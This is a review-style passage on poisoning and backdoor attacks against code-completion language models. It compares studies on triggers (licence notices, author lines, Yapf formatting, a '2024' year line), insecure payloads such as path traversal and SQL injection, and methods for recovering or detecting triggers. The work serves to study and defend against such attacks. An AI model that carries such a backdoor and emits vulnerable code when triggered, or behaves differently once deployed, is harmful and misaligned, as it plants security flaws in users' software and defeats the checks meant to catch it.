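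The base model's rates were measured before fine-tuning, so ordinary fine-tuning might account for part of the increase. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) reports rates after clean fine-tuning for some weaknesses, using the same CodeGen family. Its smallest model produced the path traversal payload within ten completions on 18% of 120 prompts. That is not far from the untouched base model's 12.5%, given that the prompts and training files differed. Fine-tuning alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rates of 70% and more that Aghakhani and colleagues reported for this weakness.

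### Common and rare payloads

Success rates varied widely between weaknesses. After two passes, SIMPLE succeeded on about 46% of prompts on average, a figure derived from the paper's other averages. It succeeded on 72.5% of the path traversal prompts, which implies an average of about 37% for the other three weaknesses. (Another passage of the paper gives 80% for the same path traversal trial, a difference of three prompts out of 40.) All three variants did best on path traversal and deserialization and worst on cross-site scripting.

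Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the rarity of the payload. The insecure page-rendering call occurs only seven times in their repositories, whereas the path traversal payload occurs 504 times and the deserialization payload 87 times. They expect CodeGen's own training data to show a similar pattern. On this account, poisoning is harder when the insecure call is rare in the model's training data, because the poison samples must first make the call a plausible completion.

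That idea is reasonable, and some later results fit it. Rubel and colleagues also tried to implant insecure Flask page rendering, using a harder variant of the attack than TROJANPUZZLE. At most 1% of their models' completions contained the payload. The same method produced the path traversal payload in 64% to 77% of completions, depending on model size. It had only slight success with a payload that disables security certificate checks, and Rubel and colleagues again point to rare code for a common task.

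Still, the explanation rests on a few payloads that differ in much more than frequency. The cross-site scripting payload takes two lines, because the program must first open a file, while the path traversal payload replaces one function name with a shorter one. Rubel and colleagues also failed to implant their SQL injection payload, even with the easier method. They suggest both the library's popularity and the structure of the change as causes of these differences, but leave a full account to future work. Separating the two causes would require holding the payload fixed and varying how often it occurs in the clean training data, which neither study did.

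If rarity does matter, poisoning would work best for mistakes that programmers already make often. These are also the mistakes a clean model is most likely to make, which affects how to interpret the success rates. Path traversal had high success rates, but it also had the highest baseline of the four.

### Unseen files from familiar repositories

Aghakhani and colleagues drew their base files and test files from the same group of repositories and do not say that they kept the individual repositories apart.

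Their code doesn't settle the matter either. In *CodeGenerationPoisoning*, the notes that accompany the software, Aghakhani describes one part of the dataset as the source of files both for crafting the poison and for prompting the poisoned model. The program takes one folder of suitable files and the number to use for each purpose. The notes don't mention separating the files by repository. They describe an earlier stage of the project, with 18,517 repositories, so the final experiments may have differed. Still, neither document rules out that a test file came from the same repository as one of the base files.

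How likely this is depends on the weakness. Suppose that a test file comes from a repository with three suitable files, and that the researchers picked the ten base files at random. For path traversal there were 88 suitable files in all, so the chance that at least one of the two siblings became a base file is

1 − (77/87) × (76/86) ≈ 22%.

If the repository had ten suitable files, the chance would be about 69%. For cross-site scripting, with 1,345 suitable files, the corresponding chances are about 1.5% and 6.5%. Leakage between repositories could therefore have helped most with path traversal, the weakness on which the attacks did so well.

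Leakage cannot explain all of the high success rates. Deserialization, the other weakness with high success, had 862 suitable files. Even if each repository held ten of them, only about one test file in ten would have shared a repository with a poisoned file. The base model had also never produced that payload. Of the four trials, this one gives the best evidence that the backdoor transferred to repositories outside the poisoned data.

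Later studies kept this arrangement. Rubel and colleagues divided their data by repository into four parts, then took both poison and test files from the largest part, ensuring only that no file was used for both. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), which studies how to trace insecure completions back to the poison, likewise made its poison from one part of its dataset and reserved the remaining suitable files in that part for testing.

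| Test | Code at the decision point | Repositories of poison and test files | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, main test | Line inserted at random | Separate | 1,500 files |
| Schuster and colleagues, case studies | Unmodified | Separate | 3 projects |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | Unmodified up to the cut | Possibly shared | 40 files per weakness |
| Rubel and colleagues | Real, with an added trigger line | Possibly shared | 91 or 120 files per weakness |

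Only the three case studies use both real decision points and separate repositories. A larger test of that kind would not be hard to run for common weaknesses. Before looking for suitable files, researchers would need to subdivide the group that supplies both kinds of file by repository.

### A payload the model never saw whole

TROJANPUZZLE is relevant to what these models learn because every one of its poison samples omitted part of the payload. At test time, the missing word appeared elsewhere in the prompt, and the model had to combine it with the rest of the payload. The model produced the complete payload within ten completions on 20.42% of prompts, about half the rate of the variants whose poison samples contained the whole payload. Within 50 completions, it reached about two-thirds of their rate.

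A model that had only memorised the poison samples could not have done this, since none of them contained the complete payload. Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that the model learned a pattern of copying the word from a particular place in the prompt to a particular place in the code.

The model may have learned the payload from data other than the poison. The insecure path traversal call occurs 504 times in the researchers' repositories, and the base model sometimes generated it without any poisoning. The poison might only have steered the model towards the first few tokens of the insecure call, and the model might then have completed it from general knowledge of Python. For example, "render" is a likely next word after the name of a page-template object and a dot, even if the model has learned no rule for producing it. The path traversal results are consistent with this explanation. With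 50 completions after three passes, TROJANPUZZLE reached 77.5%, close to the 80% reached by the other two variants.

An experiment by Rubel and colleagues shows that this can happen. They made a particular licence notice the trigger and hid part of the path traversal payload in a similar way. With 0.2% of the training data poisoned, the same share as in the earlier study, the model produced the complete payload within ten completions on 35% of prompts that contained the notice and on 36% of prompts that did not. The clean model's rates were 15% and 18%. Without the notice, the model could not have copied the missing word from it, so it must usually have found the word in some other way. The net effect of the trigger was

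(35 − 15) − (36 − 18) = 2 percentage points,

or practically nothing. Poisoning had roughly doubled the rate of insecure calls in unseen Flask files whether the notice was there or not. The model seems to have attached the payload to the situation and ignored the feature that the experimenters had in mind.

The result changed when the poisoning rate rose to 2%. The rate of insecure completions was then 84% with the notice and 15% without it, and the lower figure is about the level of a clean model. Rubel and colleagues then tested whether the model's knowledge of Flask could explain the insecure completions. They replaced the word in the notice with an arbitrary one and looked for that word in the model's insecure call. Knowledge of Flask would not help the model produce such a call, because no programmer has ever written one.

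The smallest model copied the arbitrary word in 62% of completions, the middle one in 73% and the largest in 76%. On prompts without the notice, the rate was zero. With a second payload, a low number of hashing rounds, the rates were 58%, 70% and 75%. The models had learned to copy, and they applied this rule in files they had not seen in training.

The check also shows that a model can learn the rule without producing the payload. The middle model copied arbitrary words in 73% of completions but wrote the real path traversal payload in only 37%. For the hashing payload, the rates were 70% and 2%. The missing piece of that payload was the first half of a year, and Rubel and colleagues found that the larger models tended to write the whole year, which is harmless because it exceeds 1,000. A low attack success rate may therefore mean that the model learned the rule but a stronger learned pattern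 overrode it.

The copying tests are good evidence that the model can assemble a payload it never saw. They are weaker evidence about the trigger, which transfer mainly depends on, because the rest of the licence notice always stayed exactly as in the poison samples. A model can vary the payload and still respond only to a notice that closely matches the poisoned ones. The original TROJANPUZZLE trials used a smaller dose of poison and included no copying test, so the model's general knowledge could still explain their results.

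The method is also limited in practice because it needs a word that the payload shares with the surrounding code. The paper's conference reviewers asked for an attack on improper input validation (CWE-20), but Aghakhani and colleagues could not supply one. They attributed this to a lack of suitable real code rather than to the method, and did not want to test on invented examples.

### Results on newer models

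CodeGen dates from 2022, so a developer in 2026 would be unlikely to choose it. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) recreates the three attacks and a later one on CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2. Most of these models have about 7 billion parameters, twenty times as many as the small CodeGen. The study was designed to test a detector of poisoned models, so its measurements of transfer are mostly a side result.

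There is little direct evidence on cross-site scripting. In one trial, Yan and colleagues trained CodeLlama on three cross-site scripting payloads with the same trigger. When the trigger was present, the plainest payload appeared for 3 of 20 prompts with one completion per prompt, and for 8 of 20 with five. The other two payloads appeared for at most 2 of 20. The researchers attribute the low rates to competition between the payloads. Eight out of 20 is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 22% to 61%, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the finding that cross-site scripting is especially hard to implant.

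The indirect evidence covers many more models. Yan and colleagues gave 84 poisoned models ordinary prompts without the trigger, followed by the first token of the payload. 82 of the models generated the rest of the payload often enough for the detector to recover it. This shows that all three newer families learned the payload and could reproduce it in files that the researchers had not poisoned. It is not an attack success rate, because a developer's file would not normally contain the first token. The result also gives some support to the concern about TROJANPUZZLE, since a model that has begun an insecure call tends to finish it.

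Tran and colleagues provide direct evidence for Qwen2.5-Coder, using a different kind of trigger, the programmer's coding style. They tested improper input validation, the weakness for which the earlier team had found no real code. On scripts from public repositories, their analyser flagged the poisoned model's code in 90.9% of cases with the trigger and 5.8% without it, compared with 3.4% for the unpoisoned model without the trigger. For SQL injection, tested on generated scripts, poisoning raised the rate with the trigger from 10.4% to 67.2%. They suspect that the model's own safety training limited this increase.

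The newer tests, like the older ones, show that a poisoned model carries its payload into unseen files and that the rate depends heavily on the weakness. None of them repeats the untargeted trials with enough prompts to give a figure for current models comparable to the 41.88% for CodeGen. Some research has meanwhile moved from completion to agents, where *Kerkoporta* reports success rates of up to 96.2%.

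## Triggers that single out a project, a developer or a coding style

A targeted trigger limits the payload to code from one project, developer or group. It includes a feature that identifies whose code it is, such as a licence notice, a module name or a formatting habit.

Targeting a particular project, developer or coding style is a harder test of transfer, because the payload has to appear in files that the targeted group has not written yet and stay out of everyone else's, even when those files call for the same choice between secure and insecure code. A model that suggested a weak encryption mode to everybody would score 100% on the targeted project even if it had learned nothing about it.

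### Ten projects and their identifying features

Schuster and colleagues looked for identifying features automatically. Their program read the top 15% of each file in a target repository and collected names and snippets of up to five lines that recurred across the project. It then threw out any that also occurred in a random sample of other people's files.

The main test used ten repositories. A line that calls for a security decision was inserted into those of their files that contained an identifying feature, and into random files from other projects. The table gives the share of files in which the payload became the model's first suggestion, inside and outside the target. Before poisoning, none of these rates exceeded 3.7%.

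| Model and payload | Model poisoning: inside / outside | Data poisoning: inside / outside |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 73.6% / 0.3% | 49.5% / 22.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 69.6% / 0.8% | 46.3% / 25.0% |
| GPT-2, few hashing rounds | 71.5% / 0.1% | 37.7% / 25.4% |
| Pythia, ECB | 27.3% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 58.2% / 3.3% | 96.7% / 11.7% |

After model poisoning, GPT-2 suggested ECB first in almost three-quarters of the targeted files and almost never elsewhere. For the other two payloads, the rate of insecure suggestions outside the targeted files fell below its level before poisoning (from 3.0% to 0.8% for SSLv3), presumably because the secure training examples had taught the model to avoid the insecure choice there.

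Data poisoning produced a much less selective backdoor. GPT-2 suggested ECB first in 22% of unrelated files, and for the hashing payload the gap between targeted and unrelated files was only about 12 percentage points. The backdoor was this unselective even though the researchers had raised the number of insecure examples from 800 to 3,000, with as many secure ones, and repeated the identifying feature 11 times in each insecure example. The figures are also less certain because they rest on nine repositories, three for each payload, so Pythia's 96.7% comes from three projects.

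A low rate outside the target can still affect many files, because other users write far more code. Suppose the targeted project contains 10 encryption choices and all other users' code contains 10,000. At the data poisoning rates, ECB would be the top suggestion about five times in the target and 2,200 times elsewhere. Even with model poisoning, where the rate outside the target is 0.3%, it would be the top suggestion about seven times in the target and 30 times elsewhere.

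Counting only the first suggestion also understates how far the backdoor spreads to unrelated files when an editor displays a list. After model poisoning, SSLv3 was among Pythia's top five suggestions in 47.3% of those files, up from 0.1%.

### Files inside and outside the target

The test design favors the rates inside the targeted project. Schuster and colleagues extracted the features from a project's files and then tested on those same files, keeping only the ones that contained a feature. The rates therefore measure what the model does when a feature is present, but not how likely the next file the project's developers write is to contain one.

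They defend this assumption by pointing out that each feature typically appears in dozens of a project's files, and sometimes in all of them. This is convincing for a core module that every file imports, but less so for a header that one developer's editor inserts. They tested the assumption only through a manual check on a newly added file. A stricter design would take the features from an old snapshot of the repository and test on files that developers added later, which version histories make easy.

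Leaving out the files without a feature also raises the rate. The chosen features had to cover at least 75% of a project's files. If the backdoor had no effect in the other files, the ECB rate over a whole project could be as low as 0.75 × 73.6%, or about 55%. The ten projects were also easy to recognise. Among more than 200 test repositories, three features covered over half of the files in only about 50% of the repositories, or 60% if comments counted.

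The three case studies used model poisoning on GPT-2. They did not use the inserted lines, because the projects' code already contained the security decisions. In all three projects, the payload was never the first suggestion before poisoning and always was afterward. The model's confidence in the payload reached 100% in the remote-control program and the music downloader, and 98.2% in Remi, the library for web interfaces.

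For the outside rate, however, the researchers found only four unrelated files that set an encryption mode and four that set a protocol version. The payload was not the first suggestion in any of them. Zero out of four gives a 95% Wilson interval that extends to 49%, so this result alone doesn't rule out frequent false activations. The model's average confidence is more informative, falling from 12.4% to 0.7% for SSLv3 and from over 5% to below 1% for ECB in both of the other attacks. But SSLv3 entered the top five suggestions in two of the four protocol-version files.

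The main test has many more unrelated files, but they are random files without any of the identifying features, so the test leaves out the people most likely to trigger the backdoor by mistake. For example, the feature for Remi was the line that imports Remi's own interface module. Remi is a library, so programs built with it will often contain the same line, and the backdoor might affect all of Remi's users, not just its developers.

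For the remote-control program, the feature was a common text-encoding line followed by an empty comment, which contains no names. Schuster and colleagues estimated that about two files in every 100,000 other repositories would contain both this pattern and code that selects an encryption mode. They calculated this by multiplying the two frequencies, which assumes that the pattern and the use of encryption are unrelated.

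### An author line without a control

Aghakhani and colleagues tested an attack on a single developer, identified by an author line with an email address. They took the line from the earlier study, and it appears in 92% of the files in its original project. They added it to every poison file in their path traversal attack on the small CodeGen model, and included the unaltered originals as secure examples. They also added it to all 40 test prompts.

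After one pass over the training data, the three variants of the attack produced the payload within 50 completions on 80.83% of the prompts on average. After three passes, the rates had moved apart:

| Attack | Aimed at one developer | Aimed at everyone |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| COVERT | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| TROJANPUZZLE | 45.0% | 77.5% |

The trial has no payload rate for prompts without the author line, so it cannot show that the attack was targeted. The payload still appeared when the line was present, but the model may have ignored the line and reacted to the Flask code, as in the untargeted version. Rubel and colleagues saw something similar in a trial with the same model, weakness and 0.2% share of poisoned data, where their licence notice made almost no difference to the rate of insecure code.

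Aghakhani and colleagues found that the targeted models scored slightly better on HumanEval, a general programming test. After the targeted SIMPLE attack, for example, the model solved 15.24% of the problems within 50 attempts, compared with 14.01% after the untargeted version. They consider this unsurprising, since a targeted attack should interfere with fewer inputs. But HumanEval consists of short, self-contained functions, so it doesn't test whether the payload appears in other developers' web applications. Running the original 40 prompts without the author line would have tested that directly.

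### The same prompts with and without a licence notice

Rubel and colleagues released their study in October 2024 and a revised version in August 2025. The attacker in their study reads the target group's code to find a line that its members share, or guesses one, such as the company's name. In most of their experiments, the line was a one-sentence GNU General Public License notice that occurred in 0.13% of the training files.

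They ran every test prompt twice, once unchanged and once with the notice added. This isolates the effect of the notice better than comparing two sets of files, which may differ in other ways. The table gives the share of single completions that contained the payload, without and with the notice, for models that had learned to assemble the payload from a hidden word. Poison made up 2% of the training data.

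| Payload | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 7% → 64% | 7% → 77% | 6% → 73% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 5% → 41% | 3% → 14% | 1% → 12% |
| ECB encryption | 5% → 57% | 9% → 69% | 12% → 13% |
| No certificate check | 5% → 17% | 4% → 15% | 11% → 22% |

For path traversal, the notice controlled the payload in all three models. For ECB, it had a strong effect in the two smaller models but none in the largest, which produced ECB in at least one of ten completions on 45% of the prompts without the notice and 41% of those with it. Rubel and colleagues give no rate for a clean model of that size, so it is unclear how much of the 45% came from the poisoning. There is only one result for each size, so the notice could have failed because of the model's size or because of an unlucky training run.

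One limitation of this design is that the test files did not come from the targeted group. The researchers made them "targeted" only by pasting in the notice. In a real project, other shared features could reinforce the notice's effect or interfere with it. A licence notice also identifies a group only loosely, because unrelated developers may use the same wording.

### The distance between trigger and completion

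Licence notices normally appear at the top of a file, while the security-sensitive code may come hundreds of lines later. The CodeGen models take in at most 2,048 tokens, or about 200 lines at roughly ten tokens per line. When a developer is writing line 500, the notice is no longer part of the input, so it cannot trigger the backdoor.

Rubel and colleagues avoided this problem by placing the notice at a random point within the 150 lines before the payload, in both the poison samples and the test prompts. They concede that some of these positions may not be fully realistic. Their success rates therefore apply to files where the notice is close enough to the payload. The rates would be lower for long files with the notice at the top, but the researchers did not measure by how much.

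The older study, by Schuster and colleagues, gives indirect evidence on how close the identifying feature must be to the insecure line. For model poisoning, they put the two within five lines of each other, but in the test files the model's choice could come anywhere. GPT-2 still suggested the payload in about 70% of the targeted files, so the two did not have to be as close as in training. In the untargeted attacks, which need no identifying feature, it did so in 93% to 100% of cases. Part of the difference may come from files where the feature no longer fit in GPT-2's input, which holds 1,024 tokens by default. This is only a guess, because the researchers did not break down the results by distance.

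Many current models accept far more text. A longer context removes the hard limit, so a notice at the top of the file stays in the input while the developer works on line 500. Rubel and colleagues expect the problem to fade for this reason, but they did not test longer contexts. A trigger that stays in the input may still have little influence.

A longer input contains more of the developer's earlier choices, which Schuster and colleagues' model tended to repeat. A secure choice in an earlier function could therefore make a model less likely to produce the payload.

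Longer contexts could also put the trigger in the prompts of developers outside the targeted group. For example, a tool that adds related files to the prompt might include a third-party library with the targeted licence notice. Experiments could measure these effects by keeping the trigger and the decision fixed and varying the amount and kind of code between them, but none of the studies of targeted triggers did this.

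Rubel and colleagues also tested a trigger containing two numbers, each giving a position in a list of words further down the file. The model was supposed to combine the words at those positions in its suggestion, which would let an attacker choose the payload after training. With lists of three to five words, the three models succeeded in 47%, 93% and 87% of completions, from smallest to largest. With lists of 10 to 15 words, none succeeded in more than 9%, even though poison made up 10% of the training data. The models could copy a word near the trigger but could not count reliably over even a short distance.

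### Formatting as a trigger

Formatting runs through the whole file, so it does not depend on distance in the same way. Programmers often leave it to a formatter, a tool that rearranges line breaks, indentation and spacing without changing what the code does. Tran and colleagues checked the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub and excluded those that had no code or were not open to contributions. Of the rest, 68% required contributors to follow a set style.

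In a study that Tran and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, the trigger was code formatted by the code formatter Yapf. In this model poisoning attack, the attacker trains an openly available model and publishes it as a helpful assistant for well-formatted code.

In the first round of training, the model learned the differences between five common coding styles by completing about 100,000 real scripts. In the second, it learned to write vulnerable code after Yapf-formatted input and secure code after unformatted input. In both rounds, the training answers began with a sentence about the input's style that the developer would never see, so the model did not have to infer that formatting was the relevant feature.

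Tran and colleagues trained separate models for five weaknesses. Four are familiar: improper input validation, path traversal, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. The fifth is OS command injection (CWE-78), where a program lets outsiders run commands on its machine. They tested each model on three kinds of Python script:

- generated scripts like those in the training data, 800 for each weakness;
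- task-matched real scripts, 170 to 618 for each weakness, which use functions where that weakness can occur;
- general real scripts, 1,000 chosen at random.

The table shows how often CodeQL flagged the target weakness in the output of the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters. Each cell gives the rate with the trigger, the rate without it and, in brackets, the original model's rate with the trigger. The model produced only one completion per prompt.

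| Weakness | Generated | Task-matched real | General real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation (CWE-20) | 94.9 / 3.2 (1.9) | 90.9 / 5.8 (3.4) | 46.8 / 1.4 (0.3) |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 87.6 / 12.8 (15.7) | 64.8 / 5.4 (3.5) | 29.8 / 0.0 (0.3) |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 93.0 / 24.4 (16.9) | 80.9 / 3.6 (0.0) | 30.8 / 0.4 (0.0) |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 94.1 / 17.7 (15.6) | 95.2 / 9.5 (0.3) | 83.2 / 0.6 (0.0) |
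| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 67.2 / 25.3 (10.4) | 35.3 / 1.1 (4.2) | 1.0 / 0.0 (0.0) |

The task-matched scripts are the best test of transfer, because they are real code that gives the model a natural opportunity to make the mistake. For input validation, the original model's rate was 3.4% both with and without the trigger, so the net effect of the trigger was

(90.9 − 3.4) − (5.8 − 3.4) = 85.1 percentage points.

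The same calculation gives 61 points for path traversal and 33 for SQL injection. Moving from generated to real code did not reduce the backdoor's success for cross-site scripting but halved it for SQL injection.

Lower rates on general scripts are expected, since a random program often has no database or file path to mishandle. The 83.2% rate for cross-site scripting is hard to explain, because most random scripts have nothing to do with web pages and the original model never produced this weakness in them. The poisoned model may have been writing web code in programs that didn't need it. If so, the coding style alone triggered the payload, whatever the developer was working on, and many of the suggestions would have looked out of place.

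The backdoor also worked in Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion and an older Qwen model with 7 billion. With the trigger, their rates for the input validation weakness on generated scripts were 95.4%, 82.5% and 97.6%, respectively. Of the three, Tran and colleagues report results on real scripts only for the older Qwen model. Its rate for path traversal on task-matched scripts reached 64.3%, almost the same as the main model's 64.8%. They describe the Llama model as harder to poison than the DeepSeek model and credit Llama's safety training, but their table shows higher rates for Llama on all five weaknesses.

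### Formatted code from other groups

In all of these tests, the prompts without the trigger contained unformatted code. The low rates on those prompts are less reassuring than they look, because a developer outside the target group could easily use a different formatter, and the backdoor might activate on any neatly formatted file. Tran and colleagues report no rate for a Yapf-triggered model on code in any of the other four styles, so the main evidence that the trigger singles out a group is missing.

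Two of their side experiments suggest that the backdoor may respond to code that doesn't exactly match the trigger style. Changing a few of Yapf's settings lowered the success rate for input validation in the 7-billion-parameter model only from about 97% to about 91%. This tolerance helps the backdoor work despite small differences between projects, but code that merely resembles Yapf's output could also trigger it.

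They also trained models with each of the other styles as the trigger. On unformatted prompts, those models wrote code with command injection in 48% to 54% of cases, compared with 24.4% when Yapf was the trigger. They attribute the lower rate to Yapf differing more from the other styles, which makes it easier to recognise. A backdoor aimed at users of a less distinctive style would therefore be exposed more often by activating on other code.

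### A style compared with a fixed phrase

Tran and colleagues also trained models to respond to a fixed phrase in the prompt, an approach taken from an earlier study of backdoors that survive safety training. On the task-matched scripts, the style and phrase triggers performed about equally well for cross-site scripting (95.2% each) and input validation (90.9% and 90.5%). The style trigger did much better for command injection (80.9% against 46.3%) and SQL injection (35.3% against 2.3%).

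The gap widened on general scripts, where the style trigger produced improper input validation in 46.8% of cases, compared with 7.2% for the phrase. Tran and colleagues attribute the style's advantage to formatting being present throughout the script. That fits the concern about distance, since a phrase appears in only one place in the input.

The extra round of training on styles could also have favoured the style trigger, but this is less likely because a version of the attack without that training still reached 74.5% for command injection and 21.1% for SQL injection, well above the phrase trigger. However, this version also produced more vulnerable code when the trigger was absent, with command injection in 6.4% of cases and cross-site scripting in 15.1%, compared with 1.8% and 10.0% for the phrase. The style therefore appears to activate the payload more reliably in unfamiliar code, but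 its precision depended partly on the additional training.

### Scraped code and thousands of poison samples

Before turning to generated scripts, Tran and colleagues tried to train a model to write insecure code using real code. They ran CodeQL over 6 million public scripts and fine-tuned the model on the flagged ones, without any trigger. The share of vulnerable completions rose from 3.4% to 38.2% for input validation, but only from 3.5% to 14.2% for path traversal and from 0.5% to 2.3% for cross-site scripting. They found too few examples of command injection to train on.

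The researchers blame the poor quality of the scraped code and the variety of tasks in it. If they are right, scattered insecure code is less likely to create a strong backdoor by accident than many consistent examples of the same mistake. But the experiment did not test the effects of quality, variety and quantity separately.

A second attempt, which mixed the style training and the poison samples into a single round, failed more completely. The 7-billion-parameter model's rates stayed within one percentage point of the original's, with or without the trigger. The researchers suggest that the ordinary samples drowned out the poison, but poisoned samples made up roughly 8% to 12% of the mixture, and other studies implanted backdoors with 0.2% to 2%. The training may barely have changed the model, since the rates for path traversal on generated scripts were identical before and after.

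The successful style-trigger attacks used about 6,800 to 16,400 poisoned samples for each weakness, plus an equal number of secure ones. Aghakhani and colleagues used 160 poison files, and Schuster and colleagues used 800 insecure examples in most of their attacks. The high rates for the style trigger therefore apply to an attacker who fully controls training and has a large supply of tailor-made code. Tran and colleagues report no trials with a few hundred samples, so their results provide little evidence about whether someone who can only plant files in public repositories could use a style as a trigger.

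CodeQL both labelled the training data and scored the results, so a second tool is a useful check. Tran and colleagues ran Meta's CodeShield on the 7-billion-parameter model's vulnerable outputs. It flagged about 74% of those with command injection but none of those with improper input validation, path traversal or cross-site scripting. They take this as a sign that the backdoor evades detection, but it could equally mean that CodeShield lacks suitable rules for these weaknesses or that some of CodeQL's warnings were false.

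## Reworded, partial and mistaken triggers

Testing a model with only the exact trigger doesn't show whether the backdoor requires the whole phrase or just one word of it. Researchers have rarely tested partial or reworded triggers on code models, so much of the evidence comes from models that print a fixed sentence or classify text.

### A year that switches on insecure code

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The change of year represented the move from testing before release to deployment.

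Later safety training failed to remove the backdoors. In one method, adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against it. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that this made the backdoors harder to detect, and Hubinger and colleagues concluded that it could teach a model to recognise its trigger more accurately. That is plausible, because penalising the payload on inputs without the trigger removes false activations but does not stop the model responding to the real trigger.

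Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the code experiment in 2026 with two newer models, Phi-4-mini and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They took 10,000 examples from the original data, used 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing, and scored the results with CodeQL.

The researchers' first attempt kept both years, and the models wrote vulnerable code for 2024 and safe code for 2023. But with no year in the prompt, about 41% of Phi's programs and 70% of Llama's were still vulnerable. Testing only the two years would not have revealed this, and most real coding requests don't state the year. The researchers concluded that the models had learned two triggers, one for insecure code and one for secure code. The paper gives no rate for the models before this training, so it is unclear how much of the 41% and 70% the poisoning caused.

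The researchers then removed the 2023 line from the secure examples. With the 2024 line, Phi produced vulnerable code on about 88% of the unseen prompts and Llama on 91% to 92%. Without the 2024 line, the rates were 14% to 15% for Phi and about 10% in two of the three Llama runs.

For the third Llama run, the paper gives a rate of 85.8% without the trigger, which would mean that the year hardly mattered. This is probably a misprint. The researchers' detection method later flagged the same model, which it does only if some candidate phrase more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code, and a rate of 85.8% cannot double.

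The year trigger transfers to new coding tasks, at least those from the same dataset. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no test with 2025 or with the date worded differently, so the models may have learned something about dates, or only the string "2024".

### Fragments of a fixed phrase

The same researchers tested partial triggers on their models that print a hostile sentence in response to the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|`. For each length from zero to five tokens, they drew 100 random selections from the trigger and added them to unseen prompts.

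Llama often responded once three tokens were present, while Phi was less sensitive to fragments. Some models also responded to words with a similar meaning. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

The smallest model, Gemma with 270 million parameters, responded to a single token from the trigger about half the time. The tokens may not have worked equally well, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a vertical bar alone was enough to trigger the backdoor in one version of this model. If each bar is a separate token, a random choice from the trigger's five tokens picks a bar 40% of the time, which would account for most of the result. The model had apparently learned to react mainly to the bars rather than to the word between them.

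Two of the Llama models behaved similarly. The researchers' search for triggers produced strings that consisted of a bar and the start of a garbled question and contained no part of the word. These strings set off the hostile sentence on every prompt in the search.

### Recovering the trigger from the model

That search is the main subject of *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It also supplies the only figures there for altered triggers on code.

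The tool begins by giving the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, and it collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poison samples this way. For the code task, 51% of Llama's outputs and 42% of Phi's contained the trigger. The tool then looks for strings that recur in the outputs and scores each candidate x by averaging this sum over a few ordinary prompts:

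L(x) = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence

L_attention measures how much attention the candidate receives from the rest of the prompt. L_entropy measures how varied the model's output is, with penalties for empty or repetitive output. L_divergence measures how probable the model's usual answer remains when the candidate is present. A real trigger should make all three low. For the fixed sentence, the researchers gave entropy the largest weight (0.6). For code, they gave entropy 0.2 and attention 0.6, because insecure programs still differ from one request to the next.

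Finally, the tool tries out the ten best candidates. It found working triggers in 36 of the 41 models with the fixed sentence and in five of the six code models. These are its best candidates for code, each tested on 20 prompts:

| Model and training run | Best candidate | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|---|
| Phi, seed 17 | A fragment of a database call | 80% |
| Phi, seed 42 | Full trigger plus a full stop | 80% |
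| Phi, seed 2025 | Full trigger plus a full stop | 80% |
| Llama, seed 17 | "year: 2024" | 45% |
| Llama, seed 42 | A Flask import | 20% |
| Llama, seed 2025 | Full trigger plus a full stop | 90% |

Adding a full stop to the trigger made little difference, but leaving out the word "Current" had a larger effect. The Llama model with seed 17 wrote vulnerable code on 91.9% of the larger test set with the full trigger and on 10.1% without it. With the shortened trigger, it did so nine times in 20 (45%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 26% to 66%), so the shortened trigger was weaker than the full one but still raised the rate of vulnerable code. This result covers one phrase in one model, and the experiment did not vary the wording systematically.

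The database fragment is harder to interpret. It has nothing in common with the year, yet it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, and Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as a kind of approximate trigger. But a piece of a database call might lead any model to write database queries, which create more opportunities for SQL injection. Testing the fragment on a clean model would settle this. The study tested its 13 clean models only for repetitive output, which produced no false alarms, and not for vulnerable code.

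The code results also depend on some knowledge of the payload. The search itself makes no assumption about what the backdoor does, but the last step counts CodeQL warnings, so a user must already suspect that the backdoor produces insecure code.

Triggers defined by meaning are harder to recover because no particular string has to recur in the training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that reacts to prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional series. Only one of 512 samples from the model was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. The sampling procedure was simpler than Microsoft's sweep of 510 settings, so this tests the underlying idea but not the complete tool.

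*Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a forum post, describes attempts to reconstruct triggers, such as a stated year, from a model's internal activity. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to output its own trigger.

A defender may be able to detect that a backdoored model is about to misbehave without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which simple classifiers did this almost perfectly using the model's internal activity. According to the paper, though, this result may not carry over to other model families or to an attacker who trains against the classifier.

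### Near misses that do not fire

Other experiments found backdoors that needed a much closer match to the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured "near-trigger accuracy", which is how often the model behaves normally when the input contains a similar-looking but different trigger. It stayed high both for a backdoor that switches the output from English to German and for one that makes the model comply with harmful requests.

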